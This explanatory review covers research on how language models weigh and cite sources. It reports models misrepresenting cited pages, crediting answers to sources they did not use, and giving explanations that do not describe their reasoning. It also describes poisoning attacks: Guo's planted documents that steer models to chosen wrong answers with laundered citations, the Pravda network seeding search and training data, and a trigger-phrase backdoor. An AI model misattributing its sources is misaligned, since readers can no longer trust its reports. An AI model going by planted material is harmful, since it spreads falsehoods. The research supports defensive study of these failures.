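Language models that suggest scientific references favour papers that are already highly cited. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that models' choices resembled those of human authors but favoured highly cited work more strongly. A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), found the same tendency when GPT-4o wrote reference lists. According to the summary of this research in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the models also favour recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals.

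*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the real papers they recommended had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model. The median in the four fields concerned was between 50 and 100. But people who cite normally would show a gap too. If a field has nine papers with 10 citations each and one with 910, the median paper has 10 citations, but 91% of all citations go to the famous one. The audit also counted only references that proved to be real, which may have excluded more of the obscure papers, because a model is probably more likely to garble their details. The comparison with human authors is therefore better evidence of bias than the comparison with the median paper.

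A model working from memory may name famous papers because it has seen their titles most often. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models papers to choose from, so the models didn't need to rely on memory. The researchers used 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten.

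Every model favored the same few papers. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. The models' preferences correlated at about 0.7 on average, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, though one expert completed most of the work.

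A researcher who asks eleven models what to read may therefore mistake their agreement for eleven independent opinions. If the shared preference is unrelated to the papers' quality, eleven models with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent ones under the formula for dependent sources.

Alemohammad and colleagues then tested what the models were responding to. Rewording the titles and abstracts barely changed the preferences. When they gave an abstract another paper's position in the list and that paper's invented author and year, the preference stayed with the abstract. So the preference depends on what a paper is about, and the models leaned towards core methods and theory over applications. The models may have learned from their training text which kinds of paper scientists cite, or they may have developed similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. Alemohammad and colleagues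 don't determine which explanation is right.

### Tracing the cause

Much of this evidence concerns how models behave. Schuster and colleagues assume that models learn human judgements of credibility from their training text. This is likely, but they studied finished models and did not vary the text. The research on famous papers also studied finished models without varying their training text.

The tag experiment comes closer to identifying a cause, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose which tag would be accurate and so produced the difference in trust themselves. They could not establish how that difference arises inside the model. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition with the good tag also improves its answers to related questions. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to look up only one kind.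 To test the second explanation, they trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity as it answered questions. The classifier failed in the main version of the experiment, so the model was probably not checking the tag when it answered.

Pradhan and Goley found part of the cause of their models' mistakes by examining two open models. Similar classifiers could detect, across different subjects, whether a source described a proper-sounding method. They could also detect impossible numbers when a claim appeared alone, but they did little better than chance in the four-source chat. The researchers then disrupted the model's internal representation of the words describing the method and found that those words influenced its estimate. This explains how the finished models process such a claim, but the training text that gave them the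 habit remains unidentified.

None of these experiments varied which sources appear together, so the effect of co-citation is an inference from how models learn. A direct test would train two copies of a model on text that is identical except that an invented newspaper is listed beside Reuters and the Associated Press in one version and beside gossip sites in the other. Neither version would include information about the newspaper's accuracy. Researchers could then use Schuster and colleagues' conflicting facts to measure how much weight each copy gives the newspaper. Repeating the test with the same number of mentions, written either by one author or by hundreds, would show whether the independence of the mentions affects that weight.

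## How models count repeated reports

Schuster and colleagues could make language models favour a rival claim over a government source's by printing the rival claim twice. Copies in the news are harder to recognise because they appear under different newspapers' names and often in different words. To handle them as a careful reader would, a model has to detect that the reports share an origin, use that fact in reaching a conclusion, and give the extra reports the right weight, which is zero only for exact copies. Models often detect the shared origin but don't use it, and some use it but give the extra reports the wrong weight.

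### Judges and reprints

Metales and colleagues found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of their news articles. They also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, such as that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They showed each claim to models acting as judges, along with short reports from invented newspapers, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted.

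| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Without any reports, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small models from Meta and Microsoft, accepted far more after three identical reports than after one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report, so repeating the report could add little. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be due to chance.

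The rise alone does not prove a mistake, because three reporters could have written the same short sentence independently. The last row is a cleaner test because it adds a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. A model that used the note correctly would accept as many claims as it did after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many as they had without the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash came fairly close with three reprints, but fell to 20% with ten.

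With the note about copying, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. The answers available to it may explain part of this. When the judges could also answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for 89% of the false claims after one report, and for all of them after reprints with the note. Without the note, it accepted 59% after three reprints. So when it could answer "unsure", it used the information about copying almost as it should.

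Llama 3.2 responded mainly to the number of outlets. It accepted 71% of claims that three newspapers had printed and none that one newspaper had printed three times. Because newspapers share stories, three outlets may be repeating a single report.

Reports that differed only in wording persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. When a note described the reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell to 36%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4 stayed at 97% or higher.

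Using invented claims isolates the effect of repetition, but it also removes the influence of a model's own knowledge, which is normally large. When a false claim contradicted a fact the models knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. All four judges were also well behind the best models available when the experiment appeared in November 2026, and some newer models have done much better on related tests.

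### A model that learns from the news

Metales and colleagues then simulated a small model that keeps learning from the news. Reports arrived over 30 simulated days, a judge decided which claims to accept, and the model trained on the accepted ones. Each run had 500 true claims and 171 false ones. In one attack, each false claim appeared in an original report and ten copies. In another, the copies were worded differently. In a third, two sources colluded on each false claim without copying each other.

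The defence was to show the judge only the earliest report from each copy group. A detector formed the groups by linking two articles if at least 60% of the five-word sequences found in either one appeared in both. When the researchers cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% from reprints, the detector still linked 92% of them to the original, so the simulation gave it an 8% chance of missing each copy.

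| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | Copied false claims | Reworded false claims | Colluding false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two copy groups | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4, shown all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4, shown one report per group | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |

Showing one report per group cut the share of copied false claims accepted by 24 percentage points for phi4, 22 for Llama 3.2, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim after seeing one report. With phi4 as judge, the small model learned 51% of the copied falsehoods about invented people instead of 83%.

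Counting sources without a judge worked badly. A rule that required two sources rejected the half of true claims that came from only one. It also accepted most copied lies. Each copy had an 8% chance of being missed and counted as a new source, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An attacker could therefore gain by sending more copies, much as a spammer gains by adding helper pages to a link farm.

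Text matching misses reworded articles because they share few five-word sequences with the originals. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals, so the judge saw the same reports as before.

The method cannot detect collusion. If two outlets agree to print a lie, they form two copy groups, and their reports look like those of two reporters who each confirmed a true story. Evidence of the collusion would have to come from outside the articles, such as a record showing that the outlets have the same owner.

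### Looking for new names

To catch rewrites, Metales and colleagues measured what share of a report's names, numbers and quotations were missing from an earlier report on the same subject. The news agency's story about the reservoir, for example, names the town, the water company and the laboratory, and gives the lead level. If a later story contains ten such items and only two are new, its novelty is 0.2. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. A story by a reporter who interviewed other people and obtained other figures would usually score higher.

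The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of reports that two of the researchers had both labelled independent. It caught 74% when the researchers told phi4 to invent a few plausible names and quotations while rewriting.

The test for names did much worse on journalists' own rewrites. It flagged 11 of 63 pairs of real articles based on the same source, or 17%. Journalists who rewrite an agency story usually add names and figures of their own. Matching sequences of words separated these articles from independent ones better, because some journalists leave long passages unchanged.

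The rate is also low because the test measures novelty across a whole article rather than for each claim. If a reporter adds a parent's worried quotation to the agency's story, the article contains new information but no new evidence about the lead, yet the test can count it as a separate source for the lead reading. The test also cannot distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the minister denied it.

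Metales and colleagues also ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted the claims. Showing phi4 one report per group cut its acceptance of copied false claims from 57% to 9%, of reworded ones from 67% to 14%, and of those with invented details from 67% to 34%. The result for copied claims overstates the benefit, since the researchers had used the same text detector to find those copies. Grouping did not make collusion any less effective. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

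### Paraphrases and passages

Other researchers have found that rewording can make repetition more persuasive. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 documents that took a side on them, and found that paraphrases of one argument could persuade models more than documents giving separate support. The models also favoured evidence that came first. Their explanations did not faithfully describe how they had reached their answers, so asking a model whether it counted a source twice is a poor check.

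Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) report in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that Ross and others asked models questions about fictional subjects and found that copies and paraphrases hardly improved their answers, while varied documents improved them a lot. The varied documents probably contained facts the models needed. On a controversial question, though, several versions of one argument may make that side look better supported.

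Liu, Zhou and Wang showed that models can give a passage more weight when the same words are split into several records. They gave four small open models 160 words arguing for one side of a question, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source's words into four records raised the probability that the models gave to that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The longer layout does not explain the effect of splitting, which remained when both versions had six slots with the same labels and total length.

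Retrieval systems often cut long pages into passages before giving them to a model. The model might therefore give more weight to a long article from the reservoir town's newspaper than to a short laboratory report, just because the system cut the article into four pieces.

### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often leads to several papers. A later one may analyse the same patients in a new way or follow them for longer, which can be useful, but it does not add a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish between a new paper and a new trial when they weigh medical evidence.

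One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine. The researchers gave the models the main paper on a trial called STRIVE, then asked which of two further papers was independent, a later analysis of STRIVE or a report on a separate trial. GPT-5.5 chose the report on the separate trial in all ten attempts, five with the papers in each order.

In separate requests, the researchers gave models the evidence with one paper added and asked for an overall judgment of the claim, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration. In all five attempts, GPT-5.5 said that the later STRIVE analysis was independent corroboration. It did the same in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease, after identifying the separate trial every time. It never made this mistake in 45 control attempts, which added an exact repeat or nothing at all. GPT-5.5 could recognise a copy and, when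 asked, a shared trial, but it did not take the shared trial into account when judging the claim.

Results varied among the smaller models. Qwen3-4B also identified the separate trial in all three cases and over-credited the later paper in the two where it gave usable answers. Ministral 3 8B did so in one case. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the right paper in five of ten attempts, no better than guessing, so they failed at the earlier step of identifying the separate trial.

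In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 80% to zero, and it still credited the separate trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error every time.

There are few cases here, and repeating a question five times measures how consistent a model is, not how widespread the error is. But each pair of papers had different text and results, so this test is more realistic than one using identical sentences under invented newspaper names.

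### Speakers and evidence

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested on a larger scale whether models notice that reports share a source and, separately, whether they use that fact. They gave 13 models 500 scenarios of conflicting reports, such as messages about where an object is or who has it. Each scenario named the original observers and the messengers who passed on their records, so a model could trace every report to its evidence root.

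They then changed the reports one step at a time. They repeated a message, had a second messenger pass on the same record, and finally gave the second messenger a record from a separate observation. Only the last step adds evidence. The table gives the change in how often models chose the supported conclusion, in percentage points.

| Model | Repeated message | Second messenger, same record | Separate record |
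|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +4.3 | +14.0 | +26.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, hardly changing its choices until there was new evidence. Repetition and a second messenger together moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 27 points, as much as the separate record did. GPT-6 Sol moved away from a conclusion when the message supporting it appeared twice, although repetition is not evidence against a claim.

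All five models identified where the reports came from at least 97% of the time, so differences in noticing the source do not explain these results. How the models used this information also depended on the rest of the scenario. In another set of questions, which also varied the observers' past accuracy and the quality of their evidence, separate records changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by less than one point and GPT-5.4's by 70.

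A model can also notice observers' past accuracy without using it. In some scenarios, one observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more accurate observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records never changed its conclusion. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's conclusion every time.

Experiments by Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, suggest why a model can recognize that an answer is wrong and still adopt it. They asked 12 models to check proposed answers, and separately gave the models the same proposals as information from a tool or another source. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when checking them. Inside one Llama model, the researchers could detect the judgment that a proposal was wrong, but changing that part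 of the model's internal state hardly changed its answer. In a Gemma model, the same kind of change did affect the answer.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models were most easily persuaded to make mistakes they were already inclined to make. This could matter when a model has learned an agency's error from reprints in its training data and then retrieves another reprint. The retrieved page would look like confirmation, even though it and the model's inclination came from the same story.

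### Giving dependent reports the right weight

Scenarios like Zhang's have no single correct answer, so they can show whether a model adjusts in the right direction but not whether it adjusts by the right amount. Shao and colleagues built cases with a known correct probability. Two sources each gave three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated, using four levels from fully independent to exact agreement. They told the models how the reports arose and gave them all the numbers they needed.

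When a source's three reports agree, the correct weight falls from three independent reports to one as the correlation rises.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports nearly the weight of three independent ones. From even odds, that raises a claim's probability to about 0.86 when it should be 0.65. Two older open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, gave the same reports the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight. It often repeated the starting probability, and at the two middle levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one.

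Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but a few of the 2,976 cases. They treated a reworded copy exactly like a plain one and gave a new report from the same source the correct, smaller weight. Both models therefore showed all three abilities in this setting.

The two models that could reason before answering may have had an advantage over Haiku and Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off. When the researchers told Haiku not to write out its working, the number of nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Some of what looks like poor judgment about sources may therefore be arithmetic errors made without written working.

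Telling a model to count each source once helps only if the model was overcounting. Opus and Sol became less accurate when they followed that instruction because they discarded useful reports. Shao and colleagues also cite *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao and others, in which statements about sources could weaken the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or about one to three percentage points for a claim near even odds.

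Real reports do not come with a stated correlation. In a further test, Shao and colleagues withheld it and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the numbers. No model could have matched that answer reliably without the correlation, so many of these misses were not mistakes. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, a small overcount, but it still had a correct list of which reports shared a source.

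## False provenance in AI answers

The researchers who ran these experiments knew where every report came from. Someone who asks a chatbot about the reservoir sees only an answer and a few citations, and few people open the cited pages. The citations look like a record of where the answer came from, but they may not name the pages the model used. Guo points out in *CiteShade* (2026) that a model usually writes a citation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by predicting text.

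### Support, reliability and origin

Suppose a chatbot answers that the reservoir's lead level is 12 micrograms per litre, under the legal limit of 15, and cites the laboratory's report. A careful reader could ask three questions about the citation:

1. Support: does the laboratory's report give a figure of 12?
2. Reliability: are the laboratory's reports usually right?
3. Origin: did the model get the figure from that report or from something else?

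Whether a source supports an answer, whether the answer came from it, and whether it is reliable are separate questions. If the chatbot cites a blog that gives 12, the blog supports the answer and is probably its origin, but it may not be reliable. If the chatbot takes the 12 from the blog but cites the laboratory, whose report gives 20, that is citation laundering, whether or not anyone planned it. The report neither supports the answer nor is its origin, and the laboratory's good name makes the mistake more convincing.

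The origin of the figure 12 can matter even if the laboratory's report does contain it. If the model settled on 12 first and then looked for a page to cite, it could have cited the one test that agreed with the blog and left out three that did not.

### How often citations fail

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured support and something close to reliability. The researchers put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, to ten models from five companies, all with web search. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The researchers were able to download the cited pages for 761,495 citations, and another model, GPT-4o mini, judged each of these citations. Its judgments agreed well with those of people on samples of 200.

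| Models | Citations that misrepresented the page | Citations to an unsuitable kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

By their figures, about half of all citations failed at least one of these two tests. Most pages either fully supported the sentence that cited them or did not support it at all. Partial distortions, such as a dropped qualification, were less common.

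No model did well on both tests. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official bodies but often credited them with things they had not said, while Claude Haiku described its sources accurately but took 32% of them from blogs and social media. Seo and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability and 88% of the variation in accuracy. They suspect that the companies' search systems cause these differences. That is plausible for suitability, since a model can only cite what a search returns, but models from one company also share much of their training, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of search from those of training.

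The suitability test measures authority more than reliability, because it compares the kind of publisher with the subject. On a medical question, a careful specialist's personal blog fails the test, while a ministry's page passes even if it is wrong.

An answer with many citations is likely to contain at least one bad one. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers had a citation that was inaccurate, was unsuitable or pointed to a page whose purpose didn't match the question. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations, but it gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If its errors fell at random, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 63%, probably because the errors cluster in certain answers and the number of citations varies.

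All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them at least 80% of the time. Someone who asked several chatbots would have seen only that they agreed.

Searching more does not seem to make citations more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search many pages and write a long report. As the models searched more deeply, their links still worked and the cited pages stayed on topic, but factual accuracy, the weakest part of their citations, got worse. Seo and colleagues found that answers with more citations misrepresented their sources slightly less often, but they were comparing answers from different models, and some models that cite a lot, like Claude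 Sonnet, also cite accurately. *Cited but Not Verified* is better evidence of the effect of extra searching because it varied the depth of search.

An answer's origin is harder to measure from outside the system. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored cited pages on how much of their wording appeared in the answer, how early and often the answer cited them, and how many of its paragraphs drew on them. ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per answer, and their average score was 0.27 out of 1. Perplexity cited about 16, and their average was 0.06, so many of its citations seem to have contributed little. The paper is for people who want AI systems to use their pages, and it avoids claiming that the cited pages caused the answers. If five newspapers reprint the same news agency story, all five will share the answer's wording, even if the model relied on only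 one.

### A planted document and a trusted name

Guo tested citation laundering directly in September 2026. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered 100 questions, with three documents for each. Guo replaced one of the three with a planted document that asserted a particular wrong answer, and left the evidence for the right answer in place. The trusted source was one of the genuine documents, which was relevant to the question but did not support the wrong answer.

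The model gave the chosen wrong answer to 1 of 100 questions before the planting and to 68 afterwards. In 13 cases, it also credited the wrong answer to the trusted document. The model was weak even before the planting, when it matched the correct answer on only 46 questions.

The planted documents read like ordinary reference articles and contained no instructions to the model. A filter that looks for unusual wording could not separate them from genuine text. In a collection of about 500 documents, a standard search returned the planted one in its top five results 97% of the time. A planted page on the web would compete with far more documents.

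Guo then asked which document had produced each answer, by removing the documents one at a time and running the model again. The influence of document i is

D(i) = KL(answer with all documents ‖ answer with all documents except i)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, excluding citation marks, before and after a document is removed. If the probabilities don't change, the document's influence is zero. Guo subtracts the cited document's influence from the largest influence of any document. This gap is zero when the model cites the document that influenced it most.

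Suppose a chatbot has the laboratory's report (with an influence of 0.3 on its answer), the water company's page (0.1) and a planted blog (4.0). If it cites the laboratory, the gap between the blog's influence and the report's is 3.7, which suggests that the citation is false.

In the 13 cases of false credit, the planted document had the most influence in 5 and the trusted document in 7. Guo therefore treats 5% as the main figure and regards the seven citations as honest. That seems too generous, because the trusted document did not contain the wrong answer. The measure of influence covers the whole answer, so it may reflect the trusted document's effect on the accurate details around the error. Because of this limitation, which Guo acknowledges, the real rate probably lies between 5% and 13%.

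*CiteShade* also reports that the planted document caused the wrong answer in every measured case. That result uses a narrower measure, based only on the probability of the wrong answer, and covers 20 wrong answers for each of several simpler kinds of planted text. It does not cover the kind that produced the 68 wrong answers.

Guo ran the same attack on five other small models. The table gives the results per 100 questions.

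| Model | Cited the trusted document with nothing planted | Gave the planted answer | Gave it and credited the trusted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 68 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 | 85 | 64 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41 | 88 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 80 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 91 | 30 |

Making the models give a wrong answer was much easier than controlling which document they credited. Guo concludes that models that cite more are more vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B almost never cites anything, so it can hardly give a false citation. The other five models show no clear pattern in this table. With a simpler planted text, however, false credit rose steadily across the same five, from 6 to 33 per 100, which gives some support to Guo's conclusion. All six models are far weaker than the best ones available, and these rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

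Citations also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. With nothing planted, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the second document in 25% of answers and the first in only 6%. When Guo swapped the documents' labels, the citations tended to follow the label instead of the text.

### Checking which source produced the answer

Checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch laundered citations, which by definition lack that support. However, the strict automatic checker that Guo tried also rejected 59% of citations when nothing was planted. Even a perfect checker would not identify which other document had supplied the error.

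Guo's own defence checks whether the document the model cites is the one that most influenced its answer. It runs the model once with all the documents, then once with each document left out, which takes four runs for three documents. If the cited document was not the most influential, the defence removes the most influential one and runs the question again.

On the first model, the defence caught 6 of the 13 false credits and raised a false alarm on 15% of the other answers with citations. It missed the seven in which the trusted document had the most influence. Asking the model again recovered the right answer in about 40% of flagged cases, and false credits fell from 13 to 7 per 100. When Guo changed the planted text to get around the defence, there were 21 false credits per 100 before the defence ran and 12 after.

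The defence failed on models that cite heavily, such as Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and Guo admits that it helps most where it is least needed. Even with nothing planted, these models often cited a document other than the most influential one. A threshold high enough to allow for this caught no laundering, while a low one produced false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers.

Removing one document at a time also works badly when documents copy one another. If a chatbot has all five newspapers' reprints of the agency's story, removing one leaves four, so the answer hardly changes and each reprint seems to have almost no influence. Removing all five together would show their influence, but the defence would first have to identify which reports were copies.

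### The Pravda network

People are already planting material that chatbots may find. The Pravda network, a group of websites, publishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model. Because one operation runs the sites, agreement among them adds no more evidence than a spammer's helper pages do.

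The claim that the network shapes chatbots became well known in March 2025, when the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the story as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. The audit tested 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez also said that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed to influence AI models more than human readers.

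In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues at British and Swiss universities got very different results. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site cast doubt on the claim, though about a third presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports".

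One study argues that data voids explain chatbots' citations of Pravda better than deliberate manipulation, which it calls "grooming". A data void is a subject that reputable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. The study argues that successful manipulation would make chatbots cite Pravda on all sorts of questions, but nearly all the citations came in response to narrow prompts that matched particular Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

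Citations concentrated in data voids are weak evidence against manipulation, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers. A data void explains why a search returned a Pravda page, but not why the page was there. Lawfare argues that disinformation can exploit data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes them as the target of such campaigns. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that people may create some voids artificially.

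Their results are better evidence against the stronger claim that the flood of articles changes chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation, also found that popular models rarely cite the network.

Neither audit measures how often ordinary users come across these claims, because both used prompts written to elicit them. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. Without the rules, outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard counted those answers. Alyukov and colleagues' own sample of 416 answers is closer to 52 independent ones, because each chatbot received each prompt eight times and three of the four gave nearly the same response every time.

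Both audits looked at chatbots' answers, which usually drew on a web search. Developers can block a site from search results once they know about it, but removing its articles from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) therefore looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl's archive of training text. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.) The study found 37 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

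DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from those pages, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, finished collecting text in December 2023. It tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue:

- The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.
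- It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It could not reproduce the main articles of a Chinese operation either. Their text appeared only after a browser ran the page's code, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages.

The archive therefore matters, but pages in it do not always reach a model. Even a model that can continue the RT article may call its claims false when asked. DFRLab says that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, which goes beyond this evidence. It cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a much simpler effect than changing their account of a war.

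Links from respected sites could make the problem worse. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 922 Russian-language Wikipedia entries that relied on Pravda sources. Readers of those entries see Wikipedia's name first, as in the loops that begin with unsourced edits. Common Crawl favours well-linked sites, so these links may also have helped the network get into the archive.

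Developers can filter out the network if they know its addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* describes doing this for the network and other sites under EU sanctions. Like a search engine's list of rejected pages, such a filter works only for sites someone has identified, and it misses copies of their articles on other sites.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a data void by making up a disease. She called it bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she invented a researcher and a university, mentioned the disease in a few blogs, and posted papers about it as preprints, which appear without peer review. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* dates the hoax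 to 2024.

The papers contained signs that they were fake. One paper said that it was entirely made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots nevertheless began to mention the disease. When Thunström described red eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The papers' medical style may have contributed. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which safety filters on 20 models could not reliably detect false claims in clinical language.

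Thunström's account is informal and does not give the number of conversations or compare chatbots with and without web search. She thinks the disease entered the models through Common Crawl, but a chatbot with web search could have found her pages directly. Because she had invented the disease's name, a search for it would have returned little except the hoax.

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra reported on 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. In the discussion they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and gave a reference. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), gave as grounds three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and noted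 that the authors disagreed with the decision.

Thunström believes that the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots present the disease more confidently. She is probably right, but she reports no before-and-after test. The article added authority to the claim but no evidence, since its 250 patients had dark circles and the journal had no data on bixonimania. Anyone who followed the reference and read the preprint's methods would have learned that the disease was invented. The retraction notice does not explain how the reference got into the article. The authors may have copied it, or an AI tool may have suggested it.

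### References that do not exist

Thunström's preprints existed, but language models also invent references to papers that nobody wrote. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Linardon and others in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews of mental health topics, with 176 references in total. It made up 35 of them, and 64 of the other 141 contained errors in details such as titles or dates. Only 77, or 44%, were both real and correct.

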